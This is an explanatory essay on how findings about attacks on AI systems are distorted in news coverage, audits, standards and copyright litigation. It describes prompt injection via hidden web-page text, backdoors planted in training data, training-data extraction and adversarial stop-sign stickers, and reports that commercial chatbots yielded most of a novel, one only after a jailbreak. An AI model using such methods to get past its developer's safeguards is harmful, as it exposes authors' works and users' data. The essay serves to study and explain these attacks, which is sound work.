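# How AI Vulnerability Findings Are Distorted in Governance and Audit Practice

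## What a vulnerability finding claims and who restates it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems, such as those that make a model err, reveal its training data or produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A vulnerability finding is a published result from this field: a given attack had a given effect on a given AI system under stated conditions. Courts, regulators, standards bodies, auditors and journalists use these findings, mostly secondhand. Any later account of a finding, from a news story to an audit checklist, is a restatement. Restatements nearly always have to be shorter than the paper. A restatement becomes a distortion when it would lead its reader to a belief or decision that the finding does not support.

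An invented example shows how much a vulnerability finding depends on its test conditions. Suppose that in March 2026 a research group reports recovering 40 of 1,000 customer account numbers from a language model. The group took a small model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a company's support emails. Among these it planted 1,000 fictitious emails, each containing a 16-digit account number and each repeated ten times. The group then ran the model on its own machines, gave it the opening lines of each planted email and had it complete the text 2,000 times. A number counted as recovered if it appeared correctly in at least one completion. The computing cost $300.

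The attacker in this experiment had a copy of the model, already knew how each email began, and had a list of the right answers, so "AI chatbots leak customers' account numbers" would be a poor headline for the result. Without the list, a thief would face up to 2,000 candidate numbers per customer and have no easy way to choose among them. A bank about to publish a model fine-tuned on its own correspondence should still worry, but a bank that rents a general chatbot that never saw its customers' emails learns almost nothing from the result. Nobody can tell from this experiment what happens to an email that occurs once in the data, because every planted email occurred ten times.

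### The threat model

Security researchers state such conditions in a threat model, which sets out their assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, uses the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to manipulate data to define an optimisation problem. The solution is the best attack available to that attacker. If one of these assumptions changes, the best attack may change too, so a result does not automatically carry over to an attacker who knows less or can manipulate less data.

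*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current version of the standard US taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attackers' goals by what the attacker breaks. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy gets restricted information out. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker wants the model to do something its owner has restricted.

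The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside and sends queries like any other user. Gray-box covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. These labels are coarse, since two black-box attacks can differ in whether the interface returns only text or also the probabilities the model gave to each word, and a given product may return only text. A closed product may also be vulnerable to a white-box attack, because attackers can sometimes develop an input on an open model and then use it successfully on a closed one, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

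Access is what the attacker can reach. It might be some of the training data, the weights, a fine-tuning interface that the developer offers to customers, documents that the model will read while it works, or only the ordinary query box. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) notes that research papers tend to treat an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as present or absent, whereas in practice both come in degrees.

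The attacker's budget is the part that papers and their readers most easily leave implicit, since the usual categories of goal, knowledge and capability don't list it separately. It covers queries, computing, time and money, and it can vary enormously between attacks with the same purpose. For example, one method of judging whether a record was in a training set compares the model's error on that record with a threshold, while another first trains thousands of stand-in models. Vassilev and colleagues report that the two perform similarly when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms, so a finding that one technique needs a large budget may not apply to the threat as a whole.

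### Worst cases, frequencies and whole systems

A finding that an attack worked is an existence claim, so one success is enough to refute the statement that the attack cannot happen. For this reason, researchers often give the attacker every advantage, as in white-box tests, which probe a system's defences against the worst case. Estimating how often an attack happens requires a sample of real attackers and real systems. In the invented finding, 4% is the share of planted records recovered after 2,000 tries each. If each of the 40 recovered numbers turned up exactly once, the same experiment gives one success per 50,000 completions. Neither the 4% nor the one in 50,000 is the chance that a given customer's number will leak next year.

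The attacker in a threat model may also not resemble any real attacker. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, treats this as separate from whether researchers have described the attacker clearly. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarised a July 2022 workshop of security, legal and government specialists who had similar doubts, for example about research that lets an attacker alter individual pixels of an input image. But it also found that most information about AI vulnerabilities came from research settings, security firms and companies' internal testers, that nobody systematically tracked which deployed systems were vulnerable, and that many security teams lacked the expertise to notice an attack. A short list of known incidents was therefore weak evidence that attacks were rare.

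Vassilev and colleagues call attacks on training data difficult to mount in the real world, but they describe three real cases: users who corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, mass mailings meant to mis-train Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, so a company whose model stays fixed after training faces a different problem.

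A vulnerability found in a model may not exist in the system that contains it, and the system may have vulnerabilities that the model lacks. Musser and colleagues use "AI model" for the learned parameters alone and "AI system" for those parameters plus everything around them, including sensors, preprocessing software, logical rules and hardware. An output filter may block a leak that the model alone would permit, while a connection to a company's documents may open a new attack route. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an abstraction error to test one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole.

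### The claim record

A claim record lists a finding's conditions and is short enough to include with the result. For the invented finding, it would read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Small open-weight language model, fine-tuned on support emails with 1,000 fictitious records, each repeated ten times |
| Attacker access | Full weights, plus the opening lines of each planted email |
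| Cost | 2 million completions (2,000 per record); $300 of computing |
| Success criterion | Correct 16-digit number in at least one of 2,000 completions, checked against the researchers' own list |
| Result | 40 of 1,000 records (4%) |
| Date | March 2026 |
| Not tested | Records that occur once; attackers who do not know how an email begins; hosted chatbots with filters or query limits; choosing the right number without the list |

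A finding needs a date because AI systems change after they are tested. Musser and colleagues note that a vulnerability may be short-lived if a company keeps retraining its model, and that attacks may not transfer between versions. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to come with something similar to a claim record, with explicit assumptions and validity conditions, and to lapse once these no longer hold.

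### The attack families

The invented finding is a case of extraction, which means getting a model to output its training data. Extraction depends on memorisation, the storage of particular training data in a model's weights. Memorisation is a property of the model, whether or not anyone attacks it.

In membership inference, the attacker usually already has a record and judges whether it was in the training data. Learning that it was can do harm by itself, for instance when the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs or weights to infer features of its training data. Classic versions produce something like a typical image for one of a classifier's categories, which resembles the training images without reproducing any of them.

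Model theft is the copying of a model's weights or behaviour. Many papers call it "model extraction", which is easily confused with data extraction. Model theft harms the company that built the model, while data extraction harms the people or authors whose material the model learned from. The defences also differ. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an attacker can learn about any one record, offers no guarantee against model theft because it protects only the data.

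A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an application's model treats as an instruction, such as a sentence hidden in a web page that an AI assistant reads on someone's behalf. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. The injected instruction may also request something the developer would not have trained the model to refuse, such as sending an email, which becomes harmful when the wrong person orders it. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "indirect prompt injection" for the hidden-web-page case and let plain "prompt injection" include instructions typed by the user. Their index uses the code NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, but the same code heads their chapter on direct prompting attacks,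 which also includes jailbreaks.

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase or a small white square in an image. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, but so can a supplier who tampers with the model directly. Older work on classifiers deals mostly with evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it.

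### From paper to control

A result typically starts as a research paper. The laboratory or university publishes a post or press release about it, and journalists and security vendors write it up. Later, a standards body or regulator combines it with many other results in guidance. An auditor or compliance team turns the guidance into checklist questions, and a company answers them with a control, a measure that it adopts to reduce a risk and that an auditor can test. This is the usual order, but many results skip steps. For example, a lawyer can attach a paper directly to a court filing.

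NIST's work shows the later steps in unusual detail. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 works on adversarial machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024, and wrote their taxonomy partly to inform other standards and practice guides. NIST (2026) then issued a draft outline of a "control overlay" for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. An overlay adapts entries from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular kind of system. Each sample entry ends with one or more attack codes from the taxonomy. The entry on least privilege, which limits people and programs to the access they need, lists the codes for model poisoning and data poisoning, but it cites no experiment and describes no attacker. To find the research, a reader has to follow the code to the taxonomy and from there to the papers.

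Material can change as it passes from one document to another. The overlay's entry on preventing exfiltration quotes the taxonomy's statement that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". The statement comes from the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI, but the overlay's use cases are predicting equipment failures and screening job candidates. The principle may well hold there too, though the entry offers no evidence that it does. The entry on denial of service lists the code for model theft, even though the taxonomy has a separate code for attacks that exhaust a system's computing resources. Heavy querying could signal either, and NIST presented the entries as illustrative examples for comment. In October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", the project became NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence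 Systems*. It still draws on the 2025 taxonomy.

News articles and digests also restate guidance. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, wrote that the NIST taxonomy covers "both predictive and generative AI" and that "the former focuses on creating new content". This reverses the two terms, since the 2025 edition says generative AI "develops models that can generate content". Readers who know the field will correct the error without noticing it, but a newcomer could turn to the wrong half of the document. National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* makes a subtler change. It replaces the phrase "managing the consequences of those attacks" from the taxonomy's abstract with "managing the consequences of cyber attacks on such systems", although Vassilev and colleagues expressly leave attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks to other taxonomies.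 BABL AI's *NIST Updates AI Security and Trust Taxonomy*, a digest from a firm that audits AI systems, describes the taxonomy as giving developers "actionable guidance" to "identify and counter these risks". The taxonomy discusses countermeasures, but it describes many advances in them as "empirical and limited in nature".

### What an auditor does with a control

Financial auditing has the most settled account of how to test a control. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, separates a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would achieve its objective when competent people carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if they do so. The standard also ranks the ways of gathering evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents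 and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough alone. In information security, NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* similarly has assessors determine whether controls are correctly put in place, work as intended and produce the desired outcome.

Suppose the company in the invented finding responds by stripping account numbers from emails before it fine-tunes a model on them. To test the design, the auditor asks whether stripping would keep the numbers out of the training data if everyone did it properly. To test the operation, the auditor might interview the engineer, inspect the logs and then rerun the filter on a sample of emails to see what it misses. Only the design test requires knowledge of the attack. For example, a daily limit on queries slows an attacker who must use the company's interface but doesn't affect one who has the weights, and the auditor can learn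 which attacker the researchers studied only from the finding's conditions.

Auditors nonetheless have little occasion to read the original paper. This is an inference from how audits are organised. An audit measures an organisation against a standard or its own claims, using evidence from its staff, records and machines. The standard already specifies which threats to consider, and few auditors could check that selection against thousands of papers. Musser and colleagues warn that assessing AI vulnerabilities takes technical expertise that ordinary security staff do not necessarily have. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), however, states that assessments are "not about checklists" or simple pass/fail results. For the leading AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose auditors who have access to non-public information and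 can set their own evaluation criteria. Such auditors would have much more reason to read the paper, because they would have to decide for themselves which attacker to test against.

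## When a restatement becomes a distortion

An auditor who hasn't read the original paper has to rely on someone else's restatement of it. The restatement is a distortion if a competent reader, relying on it alone, would come to believe or decide something that the finding's claim record does not support. A competent reader here is a member of the document's intended audience, such as a bank's security manager, who knows their job well but has not read the paper.

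Because the test concerns effects, a writer can distort a finding unintentionally, even using only true sentences. For example, "Researchers extracted 40 account numbers from a language model for $300" is true of the invented finding. But it could convince a manager whose bank rents a general chatbot that the chatbot might leak customers' numbers, even though the chatbot was never given the bank's emails. Misstating the cost as $350 would be an error, but it would change hardly any reader's decision.

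### Legitimate changes

Most restatements leave conditions out, usually without harm. A restatement simplifies when the missing conditions would not change the reader's decision. A bank about to publish a model fine-tuned on its own emails needs to know that an attacker with the weights can recover repeated account numbers. It does not need to know that the researchers ran 2,000 completions per email. The same omission would matter to a bank choosing a daily query limit. Whether a sentence simplifies or distorts a finding therefore depends on who will use the sentence and for what.

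Lawyers and standards writers also give technical words new meanings on purpose, as legislators have done with "robustness". Suppose a contract defines a "data leak" as any output that contains text from the training data, including output that the company's own testers obtain. The company can then call the account-number experiment a leak without misleading anyone who has read the definition. This adaptation becomes a distortion if someone later quotes the word without the definition.

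Two people can read the same claim record and draw different conclusions from it. One may expect an attack on a small open model to work on a large hosted one, and the other may doubt it. Neither distorts the finding as long as both report correctly what the researchers tested and present their own expectations as forecasts.

### Two objections from the sociology of science

The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner argued in a 1990 article that scientists use the charge of distortion to protect their authority. The article examines what he called the "dominant view" of popularisation, in which scientists produce genuine knowledge and popularisers pass on simplified or degraded versions. Hilgartner tried several ways of separating genuine knowledge from popularisation, and none worked. Scientists address students, funders and specialists in neighbouring fields as well as each other, they state claims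 with varying precision, and they may word the same fact in several ways within one paper. Yet they get to decide which simplifications are appropriate. They can simplify freely to win support for their research, then accuse a journalist of distortion for accurately repeating what a scientist said.

This is a good reason not to define distortion by who is speaking. The claim-record test applies the same standard to a paper's abstract, a university's press release and a tabloid story, and anyone with both documents can use it. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody, usually an expert, has to write the claim record and decide which conditions to include. But a journalist can at least dispute a particular line in the record, which is easier than disputing a general complaint that the press got the science wrong. For the same reason, anyone who alleges distortion should quote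 both documents.

Latour and Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of a laboratory that researched brain hormones, describes how qualifications fall away as a claim becomes a fact. It sorts statements into five types. Type 1 is conjecture, which scientists often put at the end of a paper. Type 2 is a claim accompanied by remarks about how good or general the evidence is. In type 3, the remark may have shrunk to a reference or a phrase such as "was reported to be". Type 4 is the bare assertion found in a textbook, and type 5 is so familiar that nobody in the field states it. On this account, much of the laboratory's work consists of persuading colleagues to drop the remarks.

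If accepted knowledge routinely loses its qualifications, a missing qualification does not by itself prove distortion. Latour and Woolgar also warn against reading too much into grammar. A reference can make a statement look less certain by reminding readers that somebody had to establish it, or more certain by supporting it.

The test still works because it doesn't depend on the number of qualifications. Some qualifications indicate how confident a reader should be, while others define what the claim is about. Removing "Smith and colleagues reported that" leaves the claim about the world unchanged, but removing "on a classifier that the researchers built" turns it into a claim about other machines. A restatement can fairly omit this second kind of qualification once further tests have shown that it makes no difference. Scientists in the hormone laboratory similarly accepted that a substance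 was real after independent measurements agreed. When a restatement omits such a condition, a reader can check whether anyone had run those further tests.

### Kinds of distortion

Distortions of AI vulnerability findings come in at least seven kinds. The examples below are all invented.

| Kind | Finding | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Merged attack names | A sentence hidden in a web page made an email assistant forward a private message | "Users can jailbreak the email assistant" |
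| Lost access conditions | Researchers who had a model's weights recovered training records | "Anyone who chats with the model can recover training records" |
| Widened scope | An attack worked on one small open-weight model | "The attack defeats today's chatbots" |
| Rate without its denominator | 5% of single attempts got past a filter | "The filter stops 95% of attackers" |
| Planted behaviour told as spontaneous | A model gave false answers at a code word after researchers trained it to do so | "AI model caught lying to users" |
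| Misleading analogy | Poisoned training data gave one model a backdoor | "A virus is spreading among AI models" |
| Old result told as current | A chatbot withstood every jailbreak in a 2023 test | "Tests show that the chatbot withstands jailbreaks" (written in 2026) |

A company that believes it has a jailbreak problem will watch its users, but in the first example the attacker was whoever wrote the web page. A security team that relies on the virus analogy could look for infected machines when it should be checking where the training data came from.

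The confusion can start in the research papers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed all 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found inconsistent terminology even in reputable work. Of these papers, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, so a writer who summarises this literature as being about "AI systems" widens its scope.

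Distortion can also make a threat look smaller than it is. The filter lets through 5% of attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times will get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, so "stops 95% of attackers" could be nearly the opposite of the truth. The 2023 jailbreak test would also falsely reassure a buyer in 2026 about attacks invented after it took place.

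Read alone, the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* could mislead in the same direction, by persuading a security team that sophisticated attacks are imaginary. (An attacker can use a gradient to work out how to adjust an input so that a model errs.) Apruzzese and colleagues argue that known attackers mostly use simple tactics, but that "no one can exclude the possibility" of powerful adversaries targeting these models in future. Understatement is probably harder to catch than exaggeration because it leads an organisation to do nothing, which leaves an auditor with no control to test.

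### The stop-sign stickers

A well-known experiment on road signs is a harder test of the definition than invented examples. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few black and white stickers could make an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The method, RP2, searches for one pattern that works across many photographs of the sign from different distances and angles. The researchers tested it on "two standard-architecture classifiers that we built". In the drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car, then cropped and classified every tenth frame.

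| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Two road sign classifiers built by the researchers: LISA-CNN, for 17 common US signs, and GTSRB-CNN, for German signs with US stop signs substituted |
| Attacker access | Full architecture and weights; physical access to the sign |
| Cost | Printed stickers; no figure given |
| Success criterion | The classifier gives the attacker's chosen speed limit for a hand-cropped image, having read the clean sign correctly |
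| Result | LISA-CNN: 100% of stationary images and 84.8% of drive-by frames with an abstract design; 66.67% of stationary images with "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers. GTSRB-CNN: 80% and 87.5% with an abstract design |
| Date | First version July 2017; conference version 2018 |
| Not tested | Commercial cars; attackers without the weights; detectors, which have to find the sign in a whole scene |

The hand-cropping helped the attack somewhat. When the researchers cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the classifiers gave the chosen speed limit in 70% and 60% of cases.

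The press covered the first version in August 2017. Autoblog (2017) wrote that the researchers had "figured out how to hack self-driving cars". The Drive's *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs* made the same claim in its headline, and IBTimes UK's *Tricksters can alter street signs to confuse self-driving cars* said the team analysed "the image recognition system of connected cars". Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres By Anyone* went furthest, describing tests on "an unnamed manufacturer's autonomous driving software, having previously hacked into it". The experiment involved no manufacturer's software and no hacking. A reader deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car would conclude from any of these stories that an existing one had misread a sign. The claim record doesn't support that belief, so the stories are distortions,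 mostly because they widen the claim's scope.

Other outlets' coverage was both short and accurate. Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017) explained that the researchers had trained their own AI, and quoted their statement that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". Engadget's *You can confuse self-driving cars by altering street signs* (2017) had a broad headline, but the article included the condition that attackers "know how a car classifies the objects it sees". Tech Policy Lab's *Robust physical world attacks on machine learning modules*, from a group at the University of Washington, left out most of the technical detail but referred to "the researchers' road sign classifier". This simplifies the research without distorting it, because readers still learn what the stickers fooled.

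Experts loosened the wording too, as Hilgartner would have predicted. In *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), the security specialist Schneier wrote of "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a research review, describes the sign as able to "confuse an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint". The stationary tests covered 15 combinations of distance and angle. None was beyond 40 feet, and angles above 30 degrees were tested only at five feet. The published paper leaves some room for the broad reading, because Eykholt and colleagues wrote that an attack with high success rates in both their lab and drive-by tests was "likely to be successful in commonly experienced physical conditions for cars".

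Lu and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result without distorting anything. Their paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested detectors rather than classifiers, so the two results are compatible. The sticker researchers shared their data, commented on the manuscript, and agreed that their own paper did not cover detectors. The word "currently" was well chosen, because the title dates from October 2017 and by December the sticker researchers had extended RP2 to attack the YOLO detector.

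Eykholt and colleagues summarized Lu's earlier work less carefully, writing that it showed "current detectors cannot be attacked". *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports a weaker claim, that such attacks were "not easily realized under realistic transformations". Failed attempts can't establish that no attack exists, so the stronger wording understates the threat.

### Tests on commercial cars

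Dismissing the stickers as something that works only in a laboratory would also have been a mistake. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that specially printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The result covers one system and a different attack technique, but it refutes any general claim that such attacks fail on real cars.

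Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent car models and drove them at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, checking whether each car displayed the sign it was passing. They rebuilt three published attacks, including RP2, because none of the original teams had released code. Since they couldn't see inside the cars' software, they designed the stickers using two publicly available AI models and relied on the stickers also working on the cars.

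Some of the cars recognised only stop signs or only speed limits, which left 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. The researchers ran each combination three times. The car displayed the sign all three times in 28 combinations and missed it all three times in the other two. Both failures involved stop signs and the same car, and one of the two attacks was RP2.

The attacks succeeded in two of 30 combinations overall, or 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks between models. The 6.67% should be reported with its denominator because the rate depends on which combinations are counted. The attacks succeeded in two of 12 combinations with stop signs, none of 18 with speed limits, and two of six for the vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition alone. These rates don't measure the chance that a car on the road will miss a sign.

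Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be one reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars, after seeing a sign for a second, remembered it until they had driven past its position, even if it disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers must work whenever the car could recognise it. In the 2017 experiment, the attack worked in 84.8% of frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote among frames, which the attack would win easily. But if a car remembers a correct reading, a few correct readings among the remaining 15.2% might defeat the attack. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it withstood every attack and the car that failed had it.

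The comparison between the studies has limits. In 2017, RP2 made a classifier mistake one sign for another, whereas Wang and colleagues used it to make a car miss the sign. Wang's team measured what the car displayed, so neither study showed that a car would drive itself through a stop sign.

Even so, UC Irvine's announcement (2025) broadened the result again by stating that stickers on "stop or speed limit signs" can "confuse self-driving vehicles". Wang and colleagues had written that the effect "cannot even generalize to the speed limit sign detection" on the vulnerable car. They had also chosen their four cars from a list of consumer models that included the Toyota Camry and Nissan Sentra.

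The paper also overreaches in estimating that its results are "generalizable to at least 33.2%" of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The researchers added up all sales of five brands, but they tested only one car model from each of four. Other models from the same brands may use different systems, so "at least" is unjustified. A safer summary would be that stickers designed on public AI models hid stop signs from one of the two cars that could recognise them, and did not hide speed limit signs from any of three cars.

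## Training-data extraction and its use in copyright disputes

Authors, artists and publishers have filed dozens of copyright lawsuits against AI developers. In some of these cases, the parties dispute whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Much of the early evidence comes from privacy research. Lawyers on both sides have restated the findings for judges, who can award damages and might order a company to destroy a model. Leaving out the conditions under which a finding holds can therefore have far more serious consequences here than in a news story about road signs.

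### Why the length of a match matters

Nobody can read a novel directly off a model's weights, so researchers use extraction as evidence of memorisation. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage, it must have stored that passage in some form. Failure to extract a passage doesn't show that it wasn't memorised, because the model may have refused or may have needed a different prompt.

The standard extraction test uses 100 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the training text. Researchers give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, which is about 38 words (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*).

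A much shorter match would prove little. Suppose, to simplify, that a model writing about the same events as a novel has a one-in-ten chance of producing the novel's next word each time. It would match five particular words in a row about once in 100,000 attempts, and 38 words about once in 10³⁸. Eight million words of output, the length of roughly a hundred novels, would include about 80 five-word matches by chance and almost certainly no 38-word match.

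Language models produce fluent sentences, not random words, so coincidental matches are more likely than simple arithmetic suggests. Researchers therefore need a negative control: the same test run on text that the model cannot have memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact 50-token continuation of a passage, and counted 0.1% or more as extraction. They then ran the test on Meta's Llama models using books published after the models were trained. In one of these novels, no continuation had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

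A long match doesn't show where the model's developer got the text. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced four short passages, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably memorised those lines from other sources, since both texts are widely available online.

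### The early experiments

The first papers on extracting training data from large models are now dated, but lawyers still cite them. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who led several of these papers, reviewed their use in court in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025).

In 2020 Carlini's team ran GPT-2, a distant precursor of ChatGPT, with no meaningful prompt and looked for training text in the output. The researchers checked 1,800 candidate passages by hand, searching for each on the internet, and found that the model had memorised about 600. Carlini says the team stopped there because checking was slow and 600 were enough to show a privacy problem. The figure is therefore a minimum for one small, old model, but some people have cited the paper as evidence that current models memorise only 600 examples out of billions. The 1,800 passages were only the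 candidates that the team checked, so the result doesn't mean that a third of GPT-2's ordinary output was copied.

A 2022 follow-up found that larger models memorise more, that repeated passages are easier to extract, and that a longer prompt from the original text extracts more of what follows. Another paper showed that memorisation survives the additional training that turns a raw model into a product. It described a prompt that made ChatGPT output memorised text with very high probability, though most of this text was boilerplate that appears in many places online. The finding is still worrying for a hospital, since a model trained on patient records might leak them in the same way, but it is much less useful to a novelist because copyright protects creative expression and boilerplate contains little of it.

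The most disputed early finding concerns Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Its claim record would read roughly as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Stable Diffusion, tested on 350,000 training images chosen as likely to be memorised |
| Attacker access | The model, and knowledge of which training images to look for |
| Cost | 175 million generated images, or 500 for each training image |
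| Success criterion | A very small pixel-by-pixel difference between a generated image and a training image |
| Result | 109 training images recovered |
| Date | 2023 |
| Not tested | Ordinary users' prompts; looser resemblances; the works of particular claimants; later models |

Dividing 109 by 175 million gives 0.00006%, or one in 1.6 million. Dividing it by 350,000 gives 0.03%, or one in 3,200, which is 500 times as high. Carlini calls the larger denominator "just wrong in this context". The units don't match, because the 109 are training images and the 175 million are generated ones. A training image reproduced in 200 of its 500 attempts would still count only once.

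Even when calculated correctly, the 0.03% rate doesn't estimate how often Stable Diffusion copies images in normal use. The researchers chose images that appeared many times in the training data, which raises the rate, but counted only near-perfect matches, which lowers it. They were looking for private material such as photographs of faces, and Carlini writes that a search designed around copyright might have found much more. Readers can't tell from the experiment whether 0.03% is too high or too low for ordinary users.

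### The same paper on both sides of a lawsuit

Lawyers arguing the developers' side used the lower rate. They wrote that "out of 175 million images generated", only 109 "were duplicates or near-duplicates of the training data", and concluded that researchers had "largely failed to extract expressive material". A judge who relied on this would believe that copying happened about once in 1.6 million images, and that experts had tried to extract art and mostly failed. The claim record supports neither belief, so the lawyers' account is a distortion.

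Lawyers on the other side quoted the same paper's statement that "diffusion models are explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". The statement is accurate, but it describes a step in training, in which developers add noise to an image and adjust the model according to how well it restores the original. The paper offered this as a possible reason why diffusion models memorise more than models trained with an older method, in which one network learns to fool another. In a legal filing, the sentence could suggest that developers want their product to reproduce its training images. Carlini answers that the mathematical objective differs from the developers' goal, and that nobody wants a generator that only returns what it learned from.

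Getty Images, a photo agency, cited the paper more carefully in its case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty's lawyers wrote that the model "sometimes memorizes and regenerates specific images", which is correct, though the researchers found no Getty images among those they extracted. Programmers who sued over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, relied on the 2022 study's phrase "Bigger Models Memorize More" to argue that verbatim copying was becoming more likely. The study compared models of different sizes trained in the same way. Its results don't show whether future products will copy more, because developers might make models smaller or find ways to reduce memorisation.

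Carlini praises two judges for noticing such limits. The court in the Copilot case found the study unpersuasive partly because it did not concern the plaintiffs' own code. In another case, the art website DeviantArt argued that 109 near-copies among 350,000 heavily duplicated images made the artists' claims implausible. The judge replied that it was "not appropriate to rely on the defendants' assertions" about the sample to end the case, since the artists disputed what it implied.

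The Copilot ruling says the study "concluded" that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". That attribution is questionable because Carlini, who agrees with the court's interpretation overall, writes that the team did not measure how Copilot behaves. The judge's main point still holds, because a study of other models and other people's code could not have helped these plaintiffs much either way.

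### Books in open-weight models

Copyright cases generally depend on whether someone copied a particular work, but the early papers mostly reported averages or totals. Cooper and colleagues measured individual books, testing 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They chose half the books at random and picked the others deliberately, including works by authors who had sued Meta, some popular titles and some obscure ones. All came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers, including Meta, had used for training.

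Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, but almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* from any model. Its author, Richard Kadrey, is the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Because memorisation varies so much between books, a lawyer would mislead by citing only the average for a developer or only *Harry Potter* for a plaintiff.

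Even the *Harry Potter* result can be reported as several different figures. The researchers measured how much of the book falls within passages that the model would continue correctly with at least a given probability. That share is about 96% when the minimum probability is one in a thousand, 75% when it is one in ten, and 43% when it is one in two. A court interested in what ordinary users might see would presumably care more about the 43% figure.

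This method also requires someone to supply passages from throughout the book, so it would be a poor way to pirate one. In a separate experiment, however, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and obtained a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. They needed control over how the model selects its words, which the public interfaces of commercial chatbots don't provide. They describe the result as an extreme case.

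Cooper and colleagues conclude that their results do not consistently favour either side. Some models may legally be copies of some books, which would hurt developers. But memorisation varies so much between books, even those by the same author, that it is hard for one lawsuit to represent every author.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Commercial models have filters and additional training that are meant to stop them from reproducing books. Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, using only the access that a paying customer has. They supplied a short opening passage and then repeatedly asked the model to continue. To be conservative, they counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

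| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
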